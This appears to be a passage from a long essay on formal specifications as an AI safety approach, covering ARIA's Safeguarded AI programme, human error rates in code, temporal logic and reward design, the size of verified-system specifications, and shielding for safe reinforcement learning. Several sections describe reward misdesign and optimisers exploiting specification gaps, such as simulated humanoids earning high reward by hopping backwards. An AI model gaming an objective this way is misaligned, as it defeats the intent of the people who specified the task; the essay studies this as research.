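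Hatfield-Dodds also called it "risible" to claim that people will be able to specify and verify non-trivial safety properties. A good example would easily refute this, and Hatfield-Dodds asked for one, calling the agenda "vaporware" and hoping to see a demonstration project. A commenter replied that the criticism was unfair less than a year after the paper, since several of the researchers planned to do conceptual work first and wait for AI to get better at proofs. Hatfield-Dodds added that monitoring a system as it runs would be pointless if its developers believed they had a guarantee. This seems mistaken. The guarantee depends on the world model, so it makes sense to watch for signs that the model is wrong.

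### The ARIA programme

One place to look for such a demonstration is Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple designed for the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. It has a budget of £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. It started in mid-2024 and aimed to have frontier AI do useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. Its founders hoped this would persuade people to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers.

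ARIA has changed that plan a good deal. It had meant to fund a team to develop specialised AI for the gatekeeper workflow, but cancelled the competition shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explained in an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), that general-purpose models were improving so fast that they would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA later dropped a planned round of funding for physical applications, saying that AI progress had falsified the hypothesis that high-risk, dual-use AI might not be openly available.

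Ammann has since taken over as director, with Dalrymple as adviser. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme has moved £18 million into tools for writing and checking formal models, and its first applications are in cybersecurity. Dalrymple's favourite candidate was a formally verified firewall for infrastructure such as power grids and water systems, which used to be connected by dedicated wires and now use the internet.

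Security software is among the easier things to specify, so this shift fits Hatfield-Dodds's view of where formal methods work. Hatfield-Dodds would welcome better software security but doesn't regard it as an AI safety agenda in its own right. Ammann thinks better security would limit the damage a rogue AI or a malicious person could do, giving people more time to handle the rest of the problem.

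The founders expected AI to make proofs much easier to produce, and this has held up well. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Such proofs used to take experts years. As proofs become easier to produce, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", as Ammann puts it. The programme is therefore funding software that helps people draft specifications, put into words what they know but have never written down, and find hidden assumptions in the result.

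Some of this work is slow because people have to do it. One team that ARIA funds interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, while also building mathematical models of what they do. ARIA has also invited economists, lawyers and political scientists to study how the public could govern such systems through collective deliberation, since every specification includes a decision about how much risk is acceptable. Ammann hopes for specifications "defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection", which would be hard to achieve even for a firewall.

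The latest funding call, which closed in July 2026, had one track for building and verifying security-critical components and another for adversarial evaluation. If an attacker breaks a component whose proof is sound, the mistake must be in the specification or in the assumptions around it.

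## How often people make mistakes in formal text, and how the number grows with length

Critics and supporters of short specifications both rely on a guess about how often people make mistakes when writing them. Few researchers have counted mistakes in formal specifications, but many have counted them in programs and spreadsheets, which also require people to turn what they want into statements that a machine interprets literally. The base error rate is the share of small steps that a careful person gets wrong.

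### Lines of code and spreadsheet cells

Raymond Panko of the University of Hawaii has collected error rates since the 1990s. His paper *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016) lists four industrial sets of code inspections, about 10,000 inspections in all, in which programmers read a colleague's code line by line. They found errors in 1.9, 2.0, 3.2 and 3.7 percent of lines. Panko also averaged 14 laboratory studies in which 967 people, each working alone, built spreadsheets from a written problem. They got 3.9 percent of cells wrong. The researchers who set those problems knew the right answers and could find every mistake, whereas code inspectors count only the mistakes they notice, so the true rate for code is probably higher than the inspections found.

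Spreadsheets in real use are little better. Auditors who spent several days on each of 85 spreadsheets found errors in 94 percent of them, and many of these errors mattered. *Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2000) reports that two accounting firms each found errors in 91 percent of the spreadsheets they audited, though one counted only spreadsheets whose results were off by at least 5 percent and the other counted only major errors. But an older audit of 273 spreadsheets, which reported only errors large enough to require extra tax, found them in 11 percent.

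Powell, Baker and Lawson later examined 50 working spreadsheets containing 270,722 formulas and found a lower error rate, which Bradley and McDaid (2009) give as 1.79 percent in *Error Estimation in Large Spreadsheets using Bayesian Statistics*. This rate includes formulas that produce the right result by a poor method, such as typing in a number that should come from another cell. Only 0.87 percent of the formulas gave a wrong result.

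Effort explains part of the difference. Powell's team spent 3.25 hours on the average spreadsheet, while the intensive audits took about a week of one person's time. The teams also counted different things. People write a spreadsheet formula once and copy it down a column, so a working spreadsheet has many more formulas than its author made decisions. The laboratory spreadsheets were small, mostly 25 to 50 cells, and offered fewer chances to copy formulas. An author who writes each clause of a specification from scratch is more like the laboratory participants, although most of them were students.

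Single experiments found error rates from about 1 to 21 percent, but the 21 percent rate was measured before participants could correct their mistakes. A reasonable starting point for a clause is therefore 2 to 5 percent, with a wide margin around it. *Thinking is Bad* (Panko, 2008) puts sentences, lines of code and spreadsheet formulas in this range, and purely mechanical actions such as typing at 0.2 to 0.5 percent.

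### What experience changes

Stress affects error rates more than experience does in Swain and Guttman's 1983 tables, which Panko reproduces. The tables count workers as skilled after six months' experience, and novices make at most twice as many errors as skilled workers. For tasks that require diagnosis and judgement, moderately high stress multiplies a skilled worker's usual error rate by five and a novice's by ten. Very low stress doubles the rate for both.

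Panko and Sprague compared undergraduates, MBA students with little experience of building spreadsheets, and MBA students with at least 250 hours of experience. The groups got 2.2, 2.1 and 1.1 percent of cells wrong, respectively. The experienced group's error rate was about half that of the novices, which is consistent with Swain and Guttman's ratio. Panko reports no significant difference, but the experienced group had only 17 members, so the experiment was too small to show that experience makes no difference.

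People also underestimate how likely they are to have made a mistake. In another of Panko's experiments, the median participant put the chance of having made an error at 10 percent, but 86 percent of participants had made one. An author's confidence in a specification is therefore weak evidence that it is correct.

### What authors leave out

Panko and Halverson divided spreadsheet errors into logic errors (using the wrong formula), mechanical errors (such as pointing to the wrong cell), and omissions. Omissions made up 31 percent of errors in one of their experiments and 53 percent in an experiment by Panko and Sprague.

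Panko calls the second figure an anomaly of the wording. Participants had to work out the labour cost of a wall from a sentence saying that crews of two would work three eight-hour days, which makes 48 hours of labour. Participants who forgot the crew size got 24, because they had too many numbers to remember at once. Readers of a long requirements document also have to keep many details in mind, so the anomaly may be informative about specifications.

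In those experiments, the participants left out only things that were in the text in front of them. In real work, Panko notes, an omission usually means that the author never considered some factor. Overlooking the robot that is already in the loading bay when the alarm sounds is an omission of this kind. Reviewers also find omissions much less often than other errors.

Omissions do more damage in a complete objective than in a safety constraint. If an objective omits something that people value, the system treats it as worth nothing and will give up any amount of it for a small gain elsewhere. A self-driving car whose objective rewards progress but leaves out passenger comfort has no reason to brake gently.

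### From one clause to a whole specification

Suppose an author gets each clause wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others. All *n* clauses are then right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Dijkstra made this argument about programs in 1970. Meyer (2025), in *AI for software engineering*, applies it to a program of 1,000 modules, each with a 99.9 percent chance of being correct. The whole program then has only a 37 percent chance of being correct.

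The table uses two error rates. The first, 2 percent, is typical of careful people before testing. The second, 0.2 percent, is the midpoint of Panko's range for professional software after several stages of testing, when 0.1 to 0.3 percent of lines still contain errors.

| Clauses | Chance of a mistake at 2% | Average number of mistakes at 2% | Chance of a mistake at 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 0.2 | 2% |
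| 25 | 40% | 0.5 | 5% |
| 100 | 87% | 2 | 18% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 20 | 86% |

If experience halves an author's error rate, the author can write only about twice as many clauses at the same risk of a mistake, so longer specifications soon cancel the benefit. To have a 90 percent chance of getting 100 clauses all correct, an author would need an error rate of at most about one clause in 950.

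The calculation makes several assumptions, and independence is the least realistic. In Powell's data one mistake covered about ten cells on average, which implies roughly 480 separate mistakes, or nearly ten per spreadsheet. If these had been spread at random across spreadsheets of similar size, fewer than one spreadsheet in ten thousand would have been free of mistakes. But in a related study of 25 spreadsheets, Powell's team found no errors in nine. Bradley and McDaid point out that five of those nine came from the same organisation. Some of the nine may have been small, but the pattern suggests that some authors or workplaces make far fewer mistakes than others.

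Errors in specifications also cluster. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that build verified software, includes an audit in which an agent can prove that a specification is faulty. The audit flagged 38 specifications. Seven of them, in a module that handles bitmasks, traced back to just two missing conditions. Three more failed because they didn't require the comparison between keys to behave sensibly.

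When mistakes cluster, more specifications have none, but the flawed ones have more. Suppose half of all authors never made a mistake and the other half got 4 percent of clauses wrong. The average error rate would still be 2 percent, but only 49 percent of 100-clause specifications would contain a mistake, compared with 87 percent if every author had the average rate. The flawed specifications would contain about four mistakes on average. An author who thinks that "until" in LTL allows for a clearance that never comes is likely to make the same mistake in every clause that uses "until".

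The formula also treats all clauses as equally difficult, but this matters much less. If 4 clauses in 100 are hard, with a 26 percent chance of error each, and the other 96 have a 1 percent chance each, the average is again 2 percent and the chance of at least one mistake is 89 percent. About half the expected mistakes are in the easy clauses because there are so many of them. For this reason, Panko warns against inspecting only the long formulas.

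Compilers reject misplaced parentheses, and programmers remove roughly 90 percent of the errors in a program before they deliver it, mostly by testing. But testers need to know the right answer for each test, and they usually look it up in the specification. Software that checks the form of an LTL formula accepts version (a) of the loading-bay rule, which applies only at step 0, because its form is correct.

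Mistakes also vary in seriousness. Of the 25 spreadsheets in Powell's related study, six had errors that did not affect the results, and ten had errors that did, with effects ranging from $216,806 to more than $110 million. The number of mistakes is therefore a poor guide to the harm they do, particularly when a system is searching for behaviour that the specification wrongly rewards.

### Whether longer texts have more mistakes per line

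The formula also assumes that *p* stays the same as the text gets longer. The evidence from software doesn't show error density rising steadily with size. Victor Basili and Barry Perricone reported in 1984 that the larger modules in one project had fewer errors per line, and in 2000 Norman Fenton and Niclas Ohlsson found no clear relation between size and error density in telephone-switching software. Spreadsheets seem similar. Inspectors of three large working spreadsheets found errors in 1.2, 2.2 and 2.5 percent of cells, compared with the 3.9 percent that Panko reports for the small laboratory ones, though the inspectors will have missed some.

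A longer text still has more mistakes if the density of mistakes stays constant or falls slightly. If doubling the length cut the density by a fifth, the number of mistakes would rise by 60 percent.

Errors might grow faster with length in specifications than in code because a specification's clauses have to work together. A hundred clauses form 4,950 pairs, and any pair might conflict. In *Vero*, direct conflict between specifications accounted for only one of the 38 cases. But a search for contradictions won't find two consistent clauses that together allow something nobody wanted.

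### Writing temporal logic from English

Greenman and colleagues provide the most direct measurements of people writing specifications. They began their study after two of them heard a roboticist make a mistake in a short introduction to LTL at a research talk. Neither the speaker nor the audience noticed.

Participants translated short English sentences about coloured lights or a toy locomotive into formulas in linear temporal logic (LTL). A class of 57 students who had taken four lectures on LTL got 47 percent of their answers wrong, as did 11 students from the following year's class, who explained their reasoning aloud. The error rate was 28 percent among 29 researchers who had used LTL before, most of whom worked in formal methods. Error rates were lower for translating formulas into English, at 23 to 24 percent for students and 15 percent for researchers.

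The most common mistake in all three groups was leaving out an "always", as in version (a) of the loading-bay rule. It appeared in 47 of the first class's 285 answers. The students could check that their formulas were well formed, so these are the mistakes that remain after such a check.

These rates are about ten times higher than Panko's, partly because the researchers used the questions that had produced the most misconceptions in an earlier class. In the first class they also marked 18 answers wrong that followed a reasonable but unintended reading of the English. The students also lacked a tool they normally had for checking what a formula means, which might have prevented some errors. The study therefore gives a rate for difficult clauses written without much help, and ordinary clauses should be easier. Still, at that rate, a specification with three such difficult clauses would contain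 a mistake 63 percent of the time.

The gap between students and researchers is a little under two to one, about what Swain and Guttman would predict. The comparison is rough because Greenman and colleagues reworded some questions before the researchers saw them. The participants also received the requirement as a finished sentence. In real work, the author would first have to find out what the site manager wanted and could get that wrong too.

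### Mistakes in the specifications of verified software

Experts' specifications for real systems also contain errors. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues reviewed and tested three formally verified distributed systems (programs that run across several computers) and found 16 bugs. Some could crash servers or make them return wrong results to users. The bugs came from many kinds of false assumption, and *MutDafny* (2025) attributes some of them to incorrect or incomplete specifications. One system's specification did not guarantee that each request would take effect exactly once.

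In *IronSpec*, Goldweber, Yu and colleagues (2024) examined 14 specifications for errors. Six came from real verified codebases, and all six contained bugs, ten in total. These bugs remained after the proofs were finished, even though writing the proofs requires people to work closely with the specification for a long time.

Developers of the Confidential Consortium Framework, a platform for running services that several organisations share, wrote a specification for it when it was already in use. *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework* (2024) reports that they had to correct safety violations that existed only in the specification. They also found many bugs in the code while writing the specification.

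None of these findings gives a rate per clause, because the researchers counted bugs but not the clauses they checked. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing*, a 2026 post on the blog Proofs and Intuitions, comes closest to giving a rate. Automatically generated tests showed that about 10 percent of the published, human-written specifications for widely used benchmarks were too weak. That is high, since benchmark problems are usually small and have a clear purpose, which should make them easy to specify. The figure also leaves out any mistakes the tests missed.

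### Reward functions written by hand

A reward function is also a formal specification, and usually serves as a complete objective. For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 30 people with research experience or advanced coursework in reinforcement learning to write one for a tiny grid world. Food is in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty. Its task is to avoid hunger for as many of its 200 steps as possible.

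The participants had to choose just four reward values, one each for being hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither. One correct answer is 1 whenever the agent isn't hungry and 0 otherwise. Sixteen of the 30 participants submitted rewards for which the best behaviour was not the intended one. In the easiest layouts, with food and water in adjacent corners, 83 percent of the rewards worked, compared with 47 percent when food and water were in opposite corners.

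One participant chose rewards of −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for only hungry, −0.35 for only thirsty and 1 for neither, because they thought thirst was worse than hunger. But the agent can collect 0.3 at every step by staying at the water and drinking forever. If it leaves for the food, it may become thirsty on the way and start losing 1 per step. If the food is nine steps away, the farthest in the smaller grid, the agent would reach it without becoming thirsty only about 39 percent of the time.

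Booth and colleagues found that 83 percent of participants weighed how good each state was in this way, while only about 30 percent mentioned that rewards accumulate. Almost everyone also changed the simple reward to help the agent learn faster, although every available algorithm could learn from the simple one. If the four numbers were independent clauses, a 53 percent failure rate would mean that participants got about 17 percent of them wrong. This comparison is crude because the numbers matter only in relation to each other, but it suggests that Panko's rates are too low for objectives whose parts interact.

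The study has limits. Participants had an hour and worked in a single artificial world, and seven were undergraduates. The bonus for training one of the best agents rewarded fast learning as well as a correct specification. But their trial-and-error method was realistic, since 92 percent of the 24 experts Booth and colleagues surveyed had designed their latest reward that way.

Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, used a larger problem, a simulated lunar lander with eight reward weights. Eleven practitioners with advanced degrees adjusted the weights to match an expert's preferences between pairs of video clips. Five saw only the total reward for each clip, and agents trained on their final rewards landed on the pad 20 percent of the time on average. The other six also saw a score for how well their weights agreed with the expert, and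 their agents succeeded 63 percent of the time. One person can change the result a great deal in groups this small. The unaided group's average and its standard error of 0.20 would fit one participant's agents always landing and the other four participants' agents never landing. Still, the unaided participants had changed their weights about 50 times each and were free to continue until satisfied.

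Published work contains similar mistakes. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined reward functions from research on self-driving cars. Nine of the functions allowed a comparison between a car that stays parked and one that drives halfway to its destination and crashes, and seven of those nine gave the crash the higher score.

Knox and colleagues then calculated how often a car could crash before each reward function scored driving below staying parked. Suppose that parking scores 0, a successful trip scores *S* and a crash scores −*C*. Driving and parking score equally when there are *C*/*S* successful trips for every crash. With trips of 10 km, a designer who wants no more than one crash per 100,000 km has to make the crash penalty about 10,000 times the reward for a successful trip. If the designer picks 100 for success and −50 for a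 crash, driving scores as well as parking even with a crash every 10 km. All nine reward functions allowed a higher crash rate than Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17. The strictest allowed about 2,000 times that rate.

These were research systems, one of which played a racing game, and their designers may never have meant the numbers to state an acceptable level of risk. A designer could also argue that a heavy crash penalty teaches an unskilled car never to move. Knox and colleagues answer that designers can start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the car improves. They recommend keeping such temporary incentives separate from the real objective. Of the ten papers they studied most closely, eight clearly used such incentives, and none of the eight described any separation.

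Benchmark designers still make mistakes when they write rewards. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) examined the standard rewards for training a simulated humanoid to walk and crawl. Nine of 67 trained policies earned more than 75 percent of the available reward, and two of the researchers judged the movement of all nine unnatural. The result doesn't depend only on their judgment, because the team also wrote two simple programs by hand that earned comparable rewards by hopping while facing backwards and by rocking in place.

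### What nobody has measured

None of these experiments varied the length of a specification. Greenman and colleagues studied single formulas, Booth and colleagues studied sets of four numbers, and Muslimani and colleagues studied sets of eight weights. The audits of verified systems covered larger texts but did not report how the number of mistakes changed with length. Estimating the number of mistakes in a 1,000-clause specification for an AI system therefore requires extrapolating from code and spreadsheets, and the answer could easily be 2 or 200.

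An experimenter could ask the same people to write specifications of 10, 100 and 1,000 clauses and count the errors, but would need to know the right answer for every clause beforehand, including cases the writers had not thought of. That is possible when the task is to calculate the cost of a wall, but for a household robot the list of right answers would itself be a long specification, written by people who also make mistakes.

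## How large specifications get and what they cost

Longer specifications contain more mistakes, so it matters how much people have had to write to verify real systems. The best records come from seL4, an operating system kernel, the program that divides a computer's memory and processor time among all the other programs.

### seL4

Klein, Derrin and colleagues (2009) proved that the seL4 kernel's 8,700 lines of C do what an abstract specification of about 4,900 lines requires. The specification describes what each operation achieves but not how. For example, it lets the scheduler run any thread that is ready, and the C code decides which. The proof and its libraries total about 200,000 lines.

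The seL4 team wrote the abstract specification in about four person-months. The proofs specific to seL4 took 11 person-years, and general tools and libraries took another nine. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel, estimates that the whole project took about 25 person-years, including design and documentation, and that repeating it would take less than ten. Writing the specification took between 1 and 2 percent of the total effort.

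That share is misleading, because the team went on correcting the specification during the proof. In the first stage of the proof, which connected the abstract specification to a more detailed one, the team made some 300 changes to the abstract text and 200 to the detailed one. About half of all the changes fixed errors in the algorithms or the design, and the rest made the proof easier. If the same proportion holds for the abstract text alone, the team corrected it about 150 times, or three times per 100 lines. This is close to the error rate of 2 to 5 percent per clause estimated from Panko's data. The comparison is rough, because one change may cover several lines and many of the errors were in the kernel's design, not in how it was written down. The team found these errors over years of trying to prove things about the text, so much of the effort needed to get the specification right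 was counted as proof effort.

In total, seL4 cost less than $400 per line of code, according to microkerneldude's *verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), a blog post from the seL4 team. A comparable kernel without any proof cost a half to a third as much. Trustworthy Systems compares the seL4 figure with an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for a conventional high-level security certification, which gives less assurance.

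### A compiler, two distributed systems and Amazon's designs

*Formal Verification of a Realistic Compiler* (2009) describes CompCert, a C compiler whose development was led by the paper's author, Xavier Leroy. CompCert then consisted of 42,000 lines in the proof language Coq, now called Rocq, and had taken about three person-years. Of this text, 10 percent defined what programs mean in the languages involved, 14 percent was the compiler's algorithms and 76 percent was the proof.

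*IronFleet* (2015), by Chris Hawblitzel and colleagues at Microsoft Research, covers two distributed systems. One keeps copies of a service in sync on several machines, and the other stores data across machines.

| Project | Specification | Code | Proof | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 4,900 lines | 8,700 lines | about 200,000 lines | about 25 person-years |
| CompCert in 2009 | about 4,200 lines | about 5,900 lines | about 32,000 lines | about 3 person-years |
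| IronFleet, both systems | about 1,400 lines | about 5,100 lines | about 39,000 lines | 3.7 person-years |

The IronFleet team needed 85 lines to specify what its replication system should do and 34 for its data store. Most of the other specification lines, almost 600, describe the network and the other services that the machine provides. That is about five times as many as the first two parts together. An AI system that acts in a house or a hospital has far more complicated surroundings than a program that sends packets.

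Amazon's engineers use formal specifications to check designs, not to prove anything about the code. They describe a design in TLA+, a language for systems whose state changes step by step, and a model checker searches the design for violations. In *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (2015), Chris Newcombe and colleagues list specifications of between 102 and 939 lines. Engineers who had never seen TLA+ got useful results after two or three weeks. The longest specification, for a database's replication system, exposed three bugs that took up to 35 steps to reach.

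The same list includes a data structure for a lock manager that engineers specified and checked without finding any errors. The design had a bug that could stop it from making progress, but the engineers had not checked for that. Engineers can master the specification language in weeks and still leave out a property they need to check.

### How proofs grow with the statement

*Empirical Study Towards a Leading Indicator for Cost of Formal Software Verification* (2015), by Daniel Matichuk and colleagues, tried to predict the length of a proof from the statement to be proved. They analysed 15,018 lemmas, with about 215,000 lines of proof, from seL4 and two other large projects. They measured the size of a statement by counting every definition it depends on, directly or through other definitions. Proof length grew with the square of that size. Earlier work by the same group found that effort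 grows in proportion to proof length.

If that holds, doubling the size of a statement quadruples the amount of proof it needs, and making it ten times larger requires a hundred times as much. The study concerned single lemmas, and a team can divide a large theorem into many small ones, so the amount of proof in a whole project may grow more slowly. But anyone who paid people to write proofs had a strong reason to keep specifications short. That reason is much weaker now that machines write proofs.

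### When the specification is shorter than the system

A specification helps its reader only if it is much shorter or simpler than the system it describes. Otherwise the reader might as well check the system itself. The abstract specification of seL4 is more than half as long as the C code, but it is easier to read because it leaves out pointers and memory layout. The seL4 team later proved that the specification has certain security properties, which are much shorter to state than the specification itself.

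Sorting is the standard example of a specification that is short relative to its program. *Why Don't People Use Formal Methods?* (Wayne, 2019) defines a list of integers as sorted if, for any two positions *i* < *j*, the item at *i* is at most the item at *j*. This definition takes one line and applies equally to a beginner's ten-line program and a highly tuned library. But a program that always returns an empty list would meet this requirement, so the specification must also require that the output contain the same items as the input, each as often as before. These two requirements make the specification complete, and the reason for each is easy to see.

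A compiler has a good ratio for a similar reason. The compiled program must behave as the source program allows. The definitions of the two languages are long, but a new optimisation adds only code and proof, so the reader has no more text to check.

In both examples, a good result is simple to test for but hard to produce. Business rules usually have no such test. Suppose a shop charges £4 for delivery on orders below £50 and nothing above that, except that delivery to the islands is £9 and a member's second delivery in a month is free. The program and the specification would both be lists of these conditions. Nobody can deduce the £9 from a simpler rule, because somebody just decided it. As with the French railway's payroll, checking the specification instead of the program saves the reader no work.

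Software that people use directly has the same problem, and often nobody has yet decided how it should behave. For example, somebody has to decide what a mail program does when the user deletes a message that is still loading or loses the connection while sending one. Galois's clients tend not to have answers to these questions.

### Proofs by the million lines

In the largest verification project to date, Anthropic had Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic worked with Theorem, a formal verification company, and published the results in October 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 entry points and took a few weeks. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) gives the total length in its title. Keles, who linked to the same project, put it at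 a billion lines, which may include drafts that Claude discarded. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) gives about 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction.

People had to write very little specification for this, because existing fuzz tests supplied most of it. The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that feeds random inputs to open-source code and watches for crashes. Each fuzz test is a small program that calls a library. The team converted each test, which had tried many inputs, into a formal claim that the program finishes normally on every input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. Claude wrote the proofs, and the small kernel of Rocq checked them.

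This suits formal verification well because, as Wayne points out, nobody wants random crashes. The same clause can be used for every library without interviewing clients. OpenNET reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

The guarantee still covers only a library's chosen entry points. It holds for a model in which each program runs as a single thread on a RISC-V processor, with fixed memory and a simplified Linux. Most importantly, it requires almost nothing of the output. A program that reads its input, ignores it and exits would satisfy the no-crash clause. So would a decompression library that returned the wrong file, unless the fuzz test contained an assertion comparing the result with the original. A specification that a wrong system can satisfy in this way is called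 vacuous, although here the weakness is deliberate.

Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with the bugs that remain. A logic bug is behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules of how a program should work. Such bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. For example, a program can let the wrong user in without crashing. To rule out logic bugs by proof, somebody has to make the implicit rules explicit. The project includes a step in this direction, a proof that the Linux kernel's version of the compression software zlib conforms to a published standard.

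Other projects in 2026 proved more about the behaviour of one system and needed more human work. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) verified xv6, a small teaching kernel of 6,657 lines, with the help of AI agents. The work took 102 days, including the time to develop the method. The proof is 1.6 million lines long, or about 240 lines per line of code. That is ten times the ratio for seL4, though the xv6 proof also covers the hardware in much greater detail. Kaashoek and Zeldovich did not read the proofs, but they designed the intermediate specifications and abstractions, and their prompts to the agents added up to about three times the length of their paper.

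Their main theorem is about traces, which here are records of what appears on the console. If the user types *echo hello world*, the only output the system may produce is *hello world* or one of a few listed errors. This short statement covers a lot, because a mistake almost anywhere in the kernel could lead to some other output. But it would still hold if the system printed nothing, so Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran xv6 to confirm that it does produce output. The theorem covers only a handful of commands. If the user overwrites the file that contains the shell, any console output is acceptable from then on, even after a restart. The theorem also doesn't rule out one process learning another's secrets.

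That last requirement would be hard to add in a logic that describes one trace at a time. Whether a process leaks a secret depends on what it would have printed if the secret had been different, so an author has to compare two runs. In *What TLA+ can and can't check*, Wayne (2026) warns against the enthusiasm for formal methods because people can verify only the properties they can express. Many things that people want from an AI system, such as treating two applicants alike, also require comparing runs.

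The amount that people must read has grown too. For *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) at Google had agents prove security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. The agents wrote 6.5 million lines of proof, which nobody needs to read, but the proof rests on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust. Those lines state the security properties and define how the processor behaves, and they are over five times the length of seL4's abstract specification. At Panko's rate of 0.2 percent for well-tested software, they would contain about 50 mistakes. The number may well be lower, since a definition of a processor can be tested against the chip and other projects can reuse it.

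For cryptography, the specification often already exists as a published standard in prose and formulas. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) describes how Microsoft's SymCrypt library uses such standards. Lean, another proof language, checks all the proofs and intermediate specifications, so reviewers can ignore them. Reviewers still have to check whether the formal text matches the standard, whether the team has proved the right properties, and what the proofs assume. The proofs don't cover whether the code's running time reveals a secret key, and the library's developers test for that separately.

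In *The proof is in the spec* (2026), Tolmach and Klaus agree with Ammann that the specification is now the bottleneck. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have a commercial reason to think so, but the projects above support their view. One way around the bottleneck is to write a specification once for a whole class of tasks. For *lf-lean*, a project to translate statements and proofs from Rocq to Lean, Theorem wrote a program that generates the specification for each translation, so the human work stays the same however many translations the AI does. Theorem reports a 350-fold speed-up over verification by hand. This works because all translations are correct in the same sense, which is not true of delivery charges. A mistake in the generator would also affect every specification it produces.

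### Describing systems that already exist

The figures for seL4 make specifications look like little work partly because the same team designed the kernel and could change it when the specification became awkward. Most software that people depend on was written before its specification, so the specification has to describe the software as it is.

*Escaping the Quicksand* (Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod, 2026) surveys attempts to formally specify processors, programming languages and other foundations of computing. Each success "has demanded a major project by a substantial group of researchers over many years". C is about fifty years old, but there is still no language for specifying the behaviour of C code that is nearly as well established as C itself. The lack of precise definitions has let engineers build contradictory assumptions into the same program. In the compiler GCC, one part assumes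 that it matters where a pointer came from, while a later part treats pointers as plain numbers.

An opinion article in *Communications of the ACM*, *It's the Specification, Stupid!*, estimates that a coordinated effort could produce eight to ten such "big" specifications in 100 to 120 person-years. That is 10 to 15 person-years each, at least thirty times what the first draft of seL4's abstract specification took. The article presents the result as well worth the effort, so its estimate is more likely to be too low than too high. It also describes the work as a social process, in which people with different interests have to agree on what a component should do. Machines can speed up the drafting, but they probably can't help people agree any faster.

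Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod want specifications that a computer can run as a test, to check whether the specification allows what a system did in a recorded run. They don't recommend writing the whole specification first. With such a specification, engineers can check thousands of real runs and investigate every disagreement, which may be an error in the system or in the specification. This finds many mistakes, but not all. Kaashoek and Zeldovich used the formal definition of RISC-V that the organisation responsible for the processor design has adopted, and their proof still uncovered a bug in the definition.

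### An objective for open-ended tasks

A complete objective for a robot that keeps a house in order would need a world model of the house, its contents and the people in it. The writer could not find most of this in a manual, as someone defining a processor can. IronFleet's engineers wrote more about the network than about what they wanted from their systems, and a network is much simpler than a family.

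The author would also have to say what counts as order, which is more like specifying the delivery charges than specifying sorting. A pile of bricks on the floor may be a mess or a half-finished castle, and letters on the kitchen table may be there so that somebody remembers to post them. A robot could not deduce all of this from a short principle, and another household would decide differently, so authors could not share much of the text. The specification would accept any behaviour in the cases it left out, as with the overwritten shell in xv6. An ordinary kernel does not exploit such gaps, but a robot that optimises an objective may.

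The author also could not test the text as Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod suggest, by running it against a system that already works. The nearest substitute is a record of how people keep house, but people sometimes do that badly, for reasons the record doesn't show.

Making proofs easier to produce doesn't help with any of this. Even if the author could finish the objective in 26,000 lines, the length of the trusted text for Signal, and made mistakes as rarely as the developers of well-tested software, about 50 mistakes would remain, and there would be no chip to test the text against. That is a strong argument for specifying much less than a complete objective. Dalrymple and Ammann propose to do this by stating only which outcomes a system must avoid.

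## Whether narrow safety constraints keep the specification small

The designers of a self-driving car can write down that it must never run a red light, exceed the speed limit or leave its lane, but they would find it much harder to write down how a particular passenger likes to be driven. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) proposed that people state the prohibitions in temporal logic and the car learn everything else by trial and error.

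Dalrymple hopes for something similar with far more capable systems. Their plans may be too complex for anyone to check, but according to *A list of core AI safety problems*, a team of people could check the specification and its vocabulary because requirements are generally much simpler than plans.

### How a shield works

Alshiekh and colleagues explain their method with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Each second, up to 1 litre flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in if the valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear on the valve, the controller must also keep each setting for at least three seconds. These requirements take four short clauses of LTL. Nobody knows in advance how the heater's energy use depends on the water level, so the controller has to learn how to save energy.

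Software builds the shield from the four clauses and a rough model of the tank, which contains little more than the flow rates. It treats the problem as a game in which, at each step, the environment picks any change in the water level that the model allows, and the controller then opens or closes the valve. The software finds the states from which the controller can avoid a violation forever, whatever the environment does. The shield permits only actions that keep the system in those states.

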